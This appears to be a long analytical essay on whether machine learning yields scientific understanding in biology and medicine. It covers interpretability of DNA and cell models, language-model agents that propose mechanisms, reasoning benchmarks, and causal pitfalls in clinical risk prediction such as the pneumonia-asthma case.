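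Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, from January 2026, describes how researchers then looked inside the model. Probes on its last layer accurately recovered a fragment's methylation and length, but were less accurate about where in the genome it came from. Next, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and used gradients to estimate which features mattered for the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. This surprised the researchers, who had expected methylation to matter most because earlier work had linked it to Alzheimer's.

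To test the idea, they built a much simpler classifier without Pleiades. They calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the average and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. They ran a selection procedure on 100 random resamples of the 81 people and kept the 11 candidates it chose at least 90 times. The final classifier was a logistic regression on those 11. They built other classifiers the same way from methylation and from estimates of which cells the fragments came from, then tested them all on 25 people from a second cohort.

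| Information used | AUROC in the second cohort | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types of origin | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The result for fragment length is promising, but the lower end of its interval is close to chance. The intervals for length and methylation also overlap so much that the test is weak evidence that length is more useful. The hypothesis did not come entirely from the model, because the choice of length measures drew partly on research linking short fragments to cancer.

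Goodfire calls fragment length a novel class of biomarker for Alzheimer's, which is too strong. *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Alzheimer's Disease Genetic Research*, a 2025 review, mentions an earlier comparison that found notable differences in fragmentation between patients and healthy people. *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease* also reports detecting Alzheimer's from fragmentation patterns, in a group of 645 people. These findings make it more likely that the signal is real. But the 645-person project also found that fragments change with age and in vascular, neurologic and inflammatory diseases, so the signal may not be specific to Alzheimer's.

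### Disease or blood handling

Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might track the disease or only a confounder. Blood handling is an obvious candidate for such a confounder. *Evaluation of pre-analytical factors affecting plasma DNA analysis* compared seven DNA extraction kits and found that fragment size varied significantly between them. Fragments were also shorter in plasma processed immediately after the blood draw than in archived plasma. *A standardized framework for robust fragmentomic feature extraction* found that fragment measurements from healthy people clustered by study and by kit, even after identical data processing.

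The researchers ranked the regions within each person, so a kit that shortened all fragments equally would not change the ranking, although one that affected some regions more than others still could. Staff might also have collected and sequenced the second cohort's samples differently from the first's, which makes an artefact peculiar to the Oxford samples a less likely explanation.

They also tested the final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease, where it did no better than guessing (AUROC 0.51). They suggest the signal may therefore be specific to Alzheimer's. The result doesn't rule out blood handling as the source of the signal, because a classifier that relied on how staff had treated the Alzheimer's samples would probably also fail on samples from another study.

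Several experiments would help to decide what the lengths mean:

1. Collect blood from patients and controls at the same clinics, process it in random order, and split some samples between different kits and waiting times. If the difference between patients and controls disappears, handling produced it.
2. Test the classifier on a much larger group that includes people with other dementias, vascular disease and autoimmune disease. *Cell-free DNA fragmentomes for noninvasive detection of liver cirrhosis and other diseases* studied 1,576 people with a similar range of conditions.
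3. Take regular samples from healthy older people until some of them develop Alzheimer's. If the lengths change before the symptoms, drugs prescribed after the diagnosis are not the cause.
4. Use methylation to identify which cells released the short fragments, and check for the same changes in brain or immune tissue from the same people.
5. Trigger the suspected disease process in laboratory-grown cells and see whether the fragments from the chosen regions become shorter. Then block the process, or the enzymes that cut the DNA, and see whether they return to normal.

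If the signal passed the first two tests, it could be useful for diagnosis, but explaining it would also require the last two. Short fragments are probably a result of the disease, as high creatinine is of kidney failure, so explaining the signal would mean identifying the process that shortened them.

### Tracing the effect of each DNA letter

Models that predict a laboratory measurement from a DNA sequence are easier to check, because a biologist can edit the sequence and because the measurement cannot have caused the sequence. One such model, BPNet, predicts where proteins bind along a stretch of DNA, letter by letter. Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*.

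Researchers usually calculate one attribution score for each DNA letter, covering its effect on the prediction for the whole stretch. In *Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models*, McAnany, Weilert and colleagues (2026) introduce PISA, which instead calculates a separate Shapley value for each letter's effect on the prediction at each position. In the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), a reviewer objected that PISA is an existing method, DeepSHAP, without its usual final step of combining the results. McAnany and colleagues agreed that the computation is trivial and said the novelty is in the idea and its use in biology.

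The separate scores can reveal effects that a single score hides. In fruit fly embryos, repeats of the letters CA make the DNA less accessible to proteins at the repeat and more accessible on either side. The negative and positive scores can cancel out, so the usual method may miss the repeat. When the researchers replaced 712 of these repeats with random letters in the model's input, the predicted dip disappeared but the predicted total accessibility hardly changed. This test used only the model, not flies.

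PISA also helped separate biological signal from measurement bias. Biologists map nucleosomes in yeast by cutting the DNA between them with an enzyme, MNase, and recording where each surviving fragment begins and ends. The enzyme cuts some sequences more readily than others, and an ordinary model learns this preference along with the nucleosome positions.

A letter that helps to position a nucleosome should affect both ends of the fragment equally. A letter that only influences the enzyme should affect just the end near it. For a letter near the left end, therefore:

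score for left end = effect on nucleosome + effect on enzyme

score for right end = effect on nucleosome

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves the effect on the enzyme. This works because Shapley values are additive, so if a model is the sum of two parts, each of its scores is the sum of the parts' scores. The researchers added up the enzyme effects to estimate the enzyme's preference at every position in the genome, then trained a new model that corrected for it. The method assumes that the two ends of a nucleosome behave alike. A reviewer questioned this assumption, and the researchers got the same results when they used only regions where fragment lengths varied little.

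In the corrected model, the short sequences with the strongest effects were binding sites for Abf1 and Reb1, two proteins already known to affect nucleosomes. Each site influenced the predicted positions of four or five nucleosomes. The researchers then inserted a binding site at every position in the genome, again only in the model's input, and found 4,498 barriers that the inserted site's effects did not cross. More than half were within 100 letters of a boundary that biologists had found by measuring which parts of the yeast genome touch.

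A reviewer also commented that finding Abf1 and Reb1 sites at the barriers looked circular, because a site that holds nucleosomes firmly would naturally resist the effect of a new one. The researchers then found that most barriers were not near a mapped site for such a protein. Many contained several runs of the letter A, which no known yeast protein binds.

Finally, they tested the corrected model's predictions in living yeast. In the control region of the gene PHO5, a nucleosome covers a site where a protein binds to switch the gene on. The researchers used a search program to find up to three single-letter changes that would move the nucleosome without altering the site. Two of the three changes it found created a new binding site for Abf1. When they made these changes with CRISPR, the nucleosome moved to the right, as predicted. A second design also worked, but the prediction for a third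 was wrong.

Two successes in three is encouraging, though the sample is tiny. The successes are evidence that the model has learned something about how DNA sequence positions nucleosomes in yeast. McAnany and colleagues acknowledged to a reviewer that they don't test PISA itself, because the search program needed only the model's predictions. The researchers also point out that PISA reveals rules about sequences but not which proteins carry them out.

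### Attention in models of the cell

Geneformer and scGPT, the two cell models from the autoencoder study, use attention weights to determine how much information to take from one gene when processing another. Some researchers have treated a large weight between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other. Kendiukhov (2026) tested this assumption with 37 analyses in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*.

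The weights in Geneformer's early layers matched known interactions between proteins better than chance, and those in its late layers matched known regulatory links between genes. These matches alone could have led a researcher to conclude that the model had learned how genes control one another.

Kendiukhov then used experiments in which biologists had reduced the activity of one gene at a time in K562 leukaemia cells. For 280 of these genes, he checked whether Geneformer's attention weights could identify which other genes would respond. Their AUROC was 0.704, almost the same as the 0.703 from a simple correlation between the genes' activity in unaltered cells. Ranking the genes by how much their activity normally varies from cell to cell reached about 0.88, even though this ranking is the same whichever gene the biologists altered.

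Genes that vary a lot may respond to almost any disturbance, which would also help explain why predicting the average effect works so well. A model given each gene's variance, its average activity and how often it went undetected reached an AUROC of 0.895. Adding the attention weights lowered this by 0.0004. In a second cell type, attention clearly beat correlation but again added almost nothing to the three simple measures.

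Kendiukhov also switched off some of Geneformer's 324 heads, which are sets of attention weights. Switching off the 50 heads that best matched known regulatory links did not significantly reduce accuracy, whereas switching off 20 random heads did. The difference may reflect where he measured accuracy rather than how important the heads are. The accuracy before any heads were switched off equals the score for layer 13. If he measured accuracy there, switching off heads in later layers could not have affected it, because information only flows forward. The heads that best match regulatory links tend to be in late layers, while random heads are spread throughout.

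The main result stands because the comparison with simple measures doesn't depend on this experiment. It applies only to the models' attention weights. Kendiukhov also notes that he had no decisive positive control, meaning a realistic case with known regulatory links that his tests could be shown to find.

*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* looked beyond the attention weights and reached a similar conclusion. Between 29% and 59% of the features it extracted matched known biological categories, but they scored only 6.2% on the study's measure of how specifically they reflected perturbations. The paper concludes that the models represent which genes are active together and which belong to the same pathway, but contain very little information about which genes control which others.

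### Reliability and faithfulness

Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that neither more accurate models nor better methods of reading them would be enough to fix these failures. A model is reliable if its predictions match what happens in the world. An explanation of the model is faithful if it correctly describes what the model does. Neither standard includes a check that the model and the world work in the same way.

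A model may rely on a cue that predicts the outcome only in its training data, like the hospital markings on some X-rays. Tests at new hospitals can expose this. But a misleading cue might also predict the outcome everywhere. Suppose every clinic processed the blood of Alzheimer's patients sooner than that of healthy people. A classifier could then rely on the effects of processing time and pass every test at new clinics. Researchers would discover the problem only if they deliberately processed some patients' blood late, and they would need to know something about blood samples to think of doing so.

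In their third case, the model's predictions are always right and it relies on no misleading cue. Two such models could still reach the same predictions by different internal steps, only one of which matches the steps in the living system. Faithful explanations of the two models would differ, and their reliability and faithfulness wouldn't be enough to tell which explanation described the living system.

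This argument is sound for mechanisms, but Oh and Jin also extend it to counterfactual claims, which goes too far for some models. If a model gave the right prediction for every possible edit to a yeast gene's DNA, a biologist could use it to find out what any edit would do. Woodward could count such a model as explanatory, whatever its internal steps were. The biologist would still need experiments to know that the predictions were right.

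Oh and Jin also consider building known causes into the model. A faithful explanation of such a model may describe the real system, but only at the level of detail that the designers built in. In the microRNA model discussed earlier, for example, the designers built in the biochemical equations, but the network that supplies the binding strengths may calculate them in a way quite unlike the natural process.

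They conclude that examining a model's internals can at best supply candidate hypotheses, and that even these need some support from outside the model. This is close to Sullivan's point about link uncertainty. They leave open what would count as good support.

### When reading a model has led to understanding

The cases above suggest four conditions:

1. The model really relies on the feature, so changing the feature changes the output.
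2. The feature adds something to what simple measurements already provide.
3. An experiment on the living system changes whatever the feature stands for, and the result fits the hypothesis better than its main rivals, including faults in the measurement.
4. People can use the finding to work out what would happen in a new case without running the model.

The Pleiades study provides some evidence that the first condition is met, but it includes no experiment to test the third. If fragment length proved to be a reliable sign of Alzheimer's, doctors could detect the disease better but still wouldn't know what causes it. Geneformer's attention weights fail the second condition, at least for predicting which genes respond to a perturbation.

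The yeast study comes closest. A biologist who knows that Abf1 moves nucleosomes can predict, without the model, that adding an Abf1 binding site may uncover nearby DNA. But biologists knew about Abf1 before anyone trained the model, so the CRISPR experiment mostly confirmed existing knowledge. The idea that runs of the letter A form barriers is newer, and McAnany and colleagues say nobody understands how they would. To test it, biologists could remove the runs of A from one barrier in living yeast, insert an Abf1 site beside it, and see whether the nucleosomes on the other side now move.

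## Machine learning systems that propose mechanisms

The yeast and Alzheimer's models predicted measurements or diagnoses, and researchers had to search the models for hypotheses afterwards. Posner and colleagues argue that such work interprets the model rather than the world, because ordinary training does little to make a network organise what it learns around mechanisms. They cite an experiment by Vafa and colleagues in which networks accurately predicted the paths of planets without learning Newton's mechanics.

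Other systems output something a scientist can read, such as an equation, a working simulator or a hypothesis in English, so the objection that machine learning only fits curves doesn't obviously apply to them. *Teaching AI to build scientific models* (2026), by Jakob Macke, Daniel Gedon and Stefan Wahl, divides the work into three steps: constraining models, building them and interpreting them. Anthropic, the AI company that published it, supports the three researchers' work with grants. Their research papers explain how the first two steps work.

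### Finding the parameters of a known mechanism

A simulator of a nerve cell turns parameters, such as the number of ion channels of each type, into a voltage trace. Biologists usually have the trace and want the parameters. Bayes' rule gives the answer in principle:

p(θ | x) ∝ p(x | θ) × p(θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, x for the recording, and p(θ) for how plausible the values were beforehand. For most realistic simulators nobody can calculate p(x | θ), because too many random events inside the simulation could lead to the same trace. Gonçalves, Lueckmann and colleagues (2020), in *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics*, get around this with a neural network that learns from simulations:

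1. Biologists write the simulator and choose a plausible range for each parameter.
2. A computer draws many sets of values from those ranges and runs the simulator with each.
3. The network learns to work backwards from a trace to the values that produced it. It gives a probability for each combination of values instead of one best guess.
4. The researchers enter the real recording and get the combinations that could have produced it.
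5. They run the simulator with those combinations and compare the results with the recording.

An earlier version, in *Flexible statistical inference for mechanistic models of neural dynamics* (2017), trains the network over several rounds and uses each round to choose more useful simulations for the next. *Effortless, Simulation-Efficient Bayesian Inference using Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) instead uses a network already trained on other tables of data, so the method needs fewer simulations.

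Gonçalves and colleagues applied their method to a model of the nerve cells that control the rhythm of a crab's stomach. Very different settings of the model's 31 parameters produced almost the same rhythm. The network mapped the whole region of suitable settings, whereas a method that returned only the best fit would have hidden this non-identifiability. The researchers used the region's shape to form hypotheses about how a change in one ion channel could make up for a change in another.

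In this first approach, the neural network is only a calculating tool, and the explanation comes from the people who wrote the simulator. The objection therefore does not apply, but the approach cannot discover a mechanism. If the simulator leaves out an important ion channel, the network will still return the settings that make the simulator's output best match the recording, and the last step will reveal the omission only if the match is poor.

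### Searching for the equations

Equation discovery fixes less of the model in advance. *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (Wahl, Schenk and colleagues, 2026) mentions two established methods. Genetic programming starts from random formulas, then repeatedly alters and recombines the ones that fit best. Sparse regression picks a few terms from a prepared list.

Suppose epidemiologists have daily counts of susceptible people, S, and infectious people, I, but do not know the epidemic equations. They estimate how fast I is changing each day and fit

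dI/dt = a₁S + a₂I + a₃SI + a₄S² + a₅I²

with a penalty that pushes as many of the weights as possible to zero. If the counts are accurate and cover enough of the epidemic, only two terms should remain: a₃, which equals β/N, and a₂, which equals −γ. The program has then recovered the rule that new infections depend on meetings between susceptible and infectious people.

This works only if the right term is on the list and someone measured the right variables. If people caught the disease from rats that nobody counted, the program would still return some equation in S and I. Wahl and colleagues add that these methods depend on carefully engineered search spaces and have mostly dealt with simple models.

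Even a short, exact equation may not explain the system it describes. In the blood marker example, the chance of disease is 0.2 + 0.6m, where m is 1 for carriers and 0 for everyone else. A program would easily find this simple formula, but it fits the records whichever of the three mechanisms produced them. Setting m to zero correctly predicts the effect of removing the marker under only one of those mechanisms.

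### Language models that write simulators

Wahl and colleagues use a large language model to search a much wider space, in which each candidate is a computer program that simulates the system. Their algorithm, ModelSMC, starts with a written description of the problem and a set of observations. It keeps a population of programs, each weighted by how well it accounts for the data.

In each round, the algorithm first checks how many programs still matter by calculating 1/Σw². Four programs with equal weights give 4, whereas weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 1.06. If the number is too low, the algorithm drops weak programs and copies strong ones. It then leaves some programs alone and has the language model rewrite the others, using their earlier versions and comments on how those performed. Finally, it gives each program m a new weight:

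p(x | m) = ∫ p(x | m, θ) p(θ) dθ

The marginal likelihood is the probability of the data averaged over all plausible parameter values, so it penalises programs that fit only after fine tuning. Suppose one program gives the data a probability of 0.9 for 5% of its parameter range and zero elsewhere. Its average is 0.045. Another program gives the data a probability of 0.3 for half its range and zero elsewhere. Its average is 0.15, so it gets more than three times the weight.

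Wahl and colleagues report that ModelSMC found accurate models with interpretable mechanisms in data from neuroscience and pharmacology. They prove that an idealised version converges to the correct distribution over models as the number of programs grows. The practical version only approximates the probabilities, so the proof doesn't fully cover it.

"Correct" here means correct given the data and the prior, which is how often the language model tends to write each program. Programs for the three marker mechanisms would all give the records the same probability, so the data could never change their relative weights. If the language model wrote the toxic-protein program eight times out of ten, that program would end up with about 80% of the weight, however many people doctors tested. The prior has some value, since the language model's training texts include reports of real experiments, but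 the 80% would reflect what biologists had written about other diseases rather than evidence about this one.

Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, tested a similar approach on a simulated zebrafish larva, whose workings they knew. A language model searched through many possible models of the fish's neural activity and found ones that predicted it much better than standard forecasting methods. Yet these models exploited statistical shortcuts. Giving them the fish's sensory input was necessary for recovering how the system worked, but it wasn't enough. Because the researchers could compare the models with how the simulation actually worked, which they couldn't do with a real fish, this is strong evidence that a program can look like a mechanism and still only predict.

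### Agents that also choose experiments

A research agent is a language model that works through a project in steps, such as searching papers, writing code and analysing results. In principle, it can overcome the limits of observational data by proposing an intervention. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) combines a language model with Bayesian experiment design, which ranks possible experiments by how much each should reduce uncertainty about which model is right.

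If the three marker mechanisms are equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Testing another million people in the same way would not reduce it. A large trial that cleared the marker from people's blood would reduce it by 0.92 bits on average, because the trial would show whether the marker causes the disease but could not distinguish the other two mechanisms. An agent that made this calculation would recommend the trial, but it could compare only the mechanisms it had already proposed, and someone would still have to run the trial.

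*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) reports that laboratories have confirmed findings from several such systems, but that the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is "still often anecdotal". Experiments on cells or patients are slow and expensive, and their results may fit several hypotheses, whereas in mathematics a program can check a huge number of candidate solutions very cheaply.

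### An enzyme system with no known function

The agents' best-known find in biology so far is an enzyme system whose function is still unknown, so it is not yet an explanation. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes how agents running the company's model Claude searched DNA data with only high-level direction from scientists. Bassi's *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (2026) reports that about 950 agents took part. One of them noticed a pattern of repeats by reading the DNA directly, according to Constantin's *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026). The system's central part is a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA.

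Hunt (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the announcement was controversial within weeks. Even by Anthropic's own account, nobody knows what the CRISPR-like system does. The agents found some parts of a possible mechanism, but not what those parts do or what results.

The history of CRISPR shows how much work may remain after a mechanism is proposed. Biologists noticed its repeats in a bacterium's DNA sequence in 1987. In 2005, several groups compared sequences and saw that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, which suggested a defence system. In 2007, Rodolphe Barrangou and colleagues confirmed this by experiment. Adding such stretches to bacteria made them resistant to the matching viruses, and removing the stretches made the resistance disappear.

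### A confirmed mechanism in bacteria

Google's AI co-scientist, a system of agents, proposed a complete mechanism that experiments support. Penadés, Gottweis and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a mechanism of gene transfer crucial to bacterial evolution*. The test concerned small islands of DNA in bacterial chromosomes that spread with the help of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. These islands make their own protein shells but not the tails that a phage uses to inject its DNA. A phage's tail usually fits only certain bacteria, so the biologists wanted to know how the same islands had got into several species.

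The biologists had already spent years finding the answer but had not published it. The islands' shells leave the cell without tails, pick up tails from the phages of other species, and inject the islands' DNA into whichever bacteria the tail fits. The biologists gave the AI co-scientist a short description of the problem and two earlier papers, but not their results. Its top-ranked hypothesis was that the islands use tails from a wide range of phages.

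This is an explanation by Woodward's conditions, because someone who knows it can work out that a different tail will take the island into a different species. The test is limited evidence of the agents' ability, because the title of one of the two papers already stated that the islands steal phage tails, and the agents only had to find that the tails could come from other species' phages. The experiments were also finished before the agents started, so the agents did not have to design them or interpret a confusing result.

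### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually gets steadily worse. Ren and colleagues (2024) describe its origin in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. Software from the company Insilico Medicine ranked possible drug targets, and the researchers chose TNIK, an enzyme involved in signalling inside cells. A second program generated molecules that might block TNIK. The molecule they chose, rentosertib, reduced scarring in animals, and the company then tested its safety in healthy volunteers.

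In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) report the inhibitor's first trial in patients. They randomly assigned 71 people to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks, mainly to study safety. They also measured how much air each patient could forcibly breathe out after a full breath. This rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the 18 patients who took 60 milligrams once a day and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in the 17 on placebo. The result is encouraging, but the groups were small and the 95% confidence intervals for the two averages overlapped. Insilico Medicine began a Phase 3 trial in September 2026.

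The software predicted that TNIK would make a good target but did not explain how TNIK contributes to scarring. The causal evidence came from blocking the enzyme in living animals. The Phase 3 trial can show whether the drug helps patients, but the trial alone can't show that the drug works through TNIK, because it may also affect other proteins. If it does, it is not a clean intervention on TNIK in Woodward's terms. To check, biologists could remove TNIK from scar-forming cells and see whether the drug still had an effect.

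### Scoring a stated mechanism

Laboratories cannot run such checks on every hypothesis. An easier way to judge a system is to score its hypotheses against what biologists already know, as two 2026 benchmarks do for perturbation experiments.

In *PertReason*, Kim, Gao and colleagues (2026) ask a language model whether a perturbation will raise, lower or not change a gene's activity, and which chain of interactions produces the effect. Their data cover six cell lines and four types of immune cell. They include 915,000 questions about outcomes alone, for training and validation, and another 171,000 with a reference pathway.

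To build the pathways, they searched databases of known interactions for routes from the perturbed gene to the affected one, favouring genes that are active in that type of cell. They then kept routes that implied the observed result. Suppose that biologists switch off gene A, and gene C becomes more active. If A activates B and B inhibits C, the signs multiply to give a rise:

(−1) × (+1) × (−1) = +1

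The program would keep this route. The language model's stated reason counts as correct if its steps form a connected route from the perturbation to the affected gene and include at least half the steps in the reference. The researchers can then tell which of the model's right answers come with correct reasons.

Kim and colleagues found a systematic gap between models' answers and their reasoning. Existing models sometimes reached the right answer through faulty logic or got the direction of an interaction wrong. A model they trained on the reference pathways predicted outcomes better, and its reasons contradicted its answers less often.

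The reference pathways are only how-possibly explanations. In the example, C would also rise if A inhibited a gene D that activates C, since (−1) × (−1) × (+1) is also +1, so agreement with the observed result does not show which route the cell used. Kim and colleagues call the pathways proxies and audited the evidence for them separately. A high score shows that a model can reproduce plausible routes through known biology, but a model that proposed a new and correct route could fail.

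*CellChain* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's answer depends on the evidence it receives. The researchers wrote 590 questions with answers from real experiments and asked 18 models each question under four conditions that changed only the evidence.

| Task | Questions | Options | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| How badly cells need a gene | 240 | 3 | 57.5% |
| Which signalling protein the cells received | 110 | 4 | 75.5% |
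| Which of two cell lines a drug harms more | 240 | 2 | 70.8% |

Giving models more kinds of evidence did not consistently improve their accuracy. Sometimes a model changed many of its answers but its accuracy stayed about the same, because it introduced about as many errors as it corrected.

In the drug task, the models were also given each cell line's responses to other drugs. When Xia and colleagues swapped these histories between the two cell lines, accuracy was on average 13.0 percentage points lower. This shows that the models use the histories, but the gap probably overstates how much the histories help, because swapped ones are misleading. A model could also use the histories well without reasoning about a mechanism, for example by predicting that a cell line sensitive to most of the other drugs will be sensitive to the new one. Xia and colleagues warn that accuracy doesn't show how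 a model reached its answer.

### Who understands a mechanism that a machine has stated

Suppose that an agent states a correct mechanism for a disease, experiments confirm it, and no person has worked through it. In an example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, a father tells his young son that their house burned down because of faulty wiring. The boy now knows why the house burned down, but he doesn't understand why, because he has no idea how wiring can start a fire. A biologist who accepted the agent's mechanism because of the experiments could be in the same position.

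For a short mechanism this would be temporary, because anyone can follow the account of the stolen phage tails in a few minutes and then use it on a new case. The simulators that ModelSMC writes can be hundreds of lines long, and a biologist might understand each line without being able to tell what the whole program will do. A writer in The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, fears that AI tools will skip the step of reducing a complex phenomenon to simpler principles, so that "now we can't understand the model of the brain either". Macke, Gedon and Wahl's third step, interpretation, is therefore still necessary when the model is readable code. Researchers could simplify such a program piece by piece, as Gelens and colleagues recommend for whole-cell simulations.

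Whether the machine itself understands depends partly on how understanding is defined. It could understand under Wilkenfeld's broad definition, but de Regt's definition requires a scientist who finds the mechanism intelligible.

Despite the disagreement about the word, researchers can test whether a system uses the mechanism it states. A person who grasps a mechanism can say what would happen if one step failed. Researchers could tell a language model that a drug blocks one step in the pathway it proposed and see whether its prediction changes accordingly. In PertReason, models gave right answers with wrong reasons, which suggests that current models often reach their predictions without using the mechanisms they state. Such a model has not shown understanding, even by the broader standard.

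If a future system passed such tests, doctors could get correct answers from it without understanding the disease themselves, but they would still have to ask it the right questions. The British navy had a correct remedy for scurvy but didn't know why it worked, so nobody saw a reason to ask whether limes were as good as lemons.

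## Using clinical risk predictions to choose treatments

A doctor who relies on a model has to know what it predicts. The network mentioned earlier that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk came from a 1990s Pittsburgh project that aimed to cut costs by finding patients who could safely recover at home. The network's prediction was accurate, because few of the asthma patients in the records had died, but sending such patients home because of it could have killed some of them.

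### The Pittsburgh pneumonia project

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight kinds of model in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*. Their data covered 14,199 adults at 78 US hospitals who had caught pneumonia outside hospital and whose stay ended between July 1987 and December 1988. For each patient they used 46 findings, such as age, breathing rate and blood results. They trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. About 11% of the patients died in hospital, but fewer than 1.5% died among the 30% or so whom a model predicted to be at lowest risk.

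In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) applied a program that writes if-then rules to data on the same patients. To make the rules cautious, they treated one death among the patients labelled low risk as being as bad as many false alarms. When they set that number at 30, the rules labelled 1,521 of the test patients low risk, and 15 of them died. The project's doctors thought a death rate of about 1% was low enough.

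All these patients were in hospital, so the records showed only how people fared with hospital care. Both papers therefore rely on an explicit assumption that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe a rule that cast doubt on this assumption. The rule predicted that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than others. Caruana and colleagues attribute the pattern to intensive care, which hospitals usually gave these patients straight away. The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern, and they decided not to try it on patients, although on one dataset it had an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression. They knew how to correct the network for asthma, but they were more worried about similar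 patterns that nobody had noticed, for example among pregnant women. They used logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but they could see and change the weight on asthma.

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed data from the same 14,199 patients using a model that adds up a separate curve for each finding and a few terms for pairs of findings. It predicted slightly better than logistic regression (0.857 against 0.843), and doctors can look at every curve. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to protect patients, probably for similar reasons.

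The usual explanation of the asthma pattern is not certain. In a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) said the doctors on the project thought these patients had "probably" received faster and more intensive treatment. He also said people with asthma may notice breathing trouble sooner and reach hospital earlier. Doctors may also have admitted people with asthma even when their pneumonia was mild, which would lower the death rate in a database of inpatients. All three explanations fit the recorded deaths, but sending asthma patients home would be much less dangerous if they had simply been less ill.

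### Three quantities a doctor might want

Suppose the intensive care explanation is right, and half the pneumonia patients at a hypothetical hospital have asthma. If they stayed at home, 20% of the patients with asthma and 10% of the others would die. The hospital admits them all. It gives the patients with asthma intensive care, which cuts their death rate to 6%, and gives the others ordinary care, which for simplicity we assume leaves their death rate at 10%.

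| | Asthma | No asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under current care | 6% | 10% |
| Risk if untreated, at home | 20% | 10% |
| Reduction due to hospital care | 14 points | 0 points |

A model trained on the hospital's records will predict a 6% risk of death for patients with asthma and 10% for the rest. These predictions are perfectly calibrated and will stay accurate for new patients as long as the hospital keeps treating patients the same way. If the hospital starts sending home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, deaths among patients with asthma will rise from 6 to 20 in every 100.

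The model estimates the risk under current care, but the decision depends on how hospital care would change that risk. Caruana points out that an insurer setting money aside for next year's patients would want the 6% figure, so whether the model is suitable depends on what it is used for.

Deleting asthma from the model's inputs would not solve the problem. The model would then predict 8% for everybody, still far below 20%. With more inputs, it could also partly infer who has asthma from findings such as wheezing. Raising the asthma weight by hand is safer, but somebody has to choose the new weight, and the hospital's records don't contain the information needed to choose it.

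### What records can and cannot show

To estimate the risk under current care, researchers only need future patients and their care to resemble those in the records. Estimating the risk without treatment, or P(death | X, do(no treatment)) in the notation used earlier, takes stronger assumptions. Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects*, list four:

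- **Exchangeability:** among patients with the same recorded characteristics, those who got the treatment and those who didn't would have had the same average outcome if doctors had treated them alike.
- **Positivity:** every kind of patient has some chance of getting the treatment and some chance of not getting it.
- **Consistency:** the recorded outcome of a treated patient is the outcome that the treatment in question would produce.
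- **No interference:** treating one patient doesn't affect another's outcome.

If all four hold, the effect of a treatment T on patients with characteristics x is a difference between two ordinary probabilities:

effect(x) = P(Y = 1 | T = 1, X = x) − P(Y = 1 | T = 0, X = x)

Positivity fails at the invented hospital because the hospital never sent anyone home. It failed in the Pittsburgh data for the same reason. Cooper and colleagues planned to continue with a second dataset that included patients treated at home.

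Such data can still mislead if exchangeability fails. Suppose that a fifth of the patients with asthma have mild pneumonia and a 4% risk of dying at home, while the others have a 24% risk, which gives the same 20% average. Hospital care cuts each risk by 70%, to 1.2% and 7.2%. If doctors send the mild cases home and admit the rest, 4% of the patients at home will die, compared with 7.2% of those in hospital, so hospital care will appear to increase the risk of death. Recording how ill each patient was would help only if some patients at each level of illness went home and others were admitted.

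Confusion about treatment also affects risk scores in everyday use. The British score QRISK estimates a person's risk of heart disease or stroke over ten years. According to *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions*, under the national guideline, doctors should consider cholesterol-lowering drugs called statins for anyone with a risk above 10%. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Treatment Drop-in*, explain that this use of a score assumes it gives the risk without treatment. Developers often try to ensure this by leaving people who already take the drug out of their data. But some of the remaining people start taking it during the ten years, which Sperrin and colleagues call treatment drop-in.

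Drop-in can push a patient's predicted risk below the treatment threshold. Suppose a group of people would have an 11% risk without statins. If half of them start statins soon after enrolling in the study used to develop the score, and the drug cuts their risk by a quarter to 8.25%, the group's recorded risk will be about 9.6%. A similar new patient would score below the 10% threshold, and her doctor might not offer her statins.

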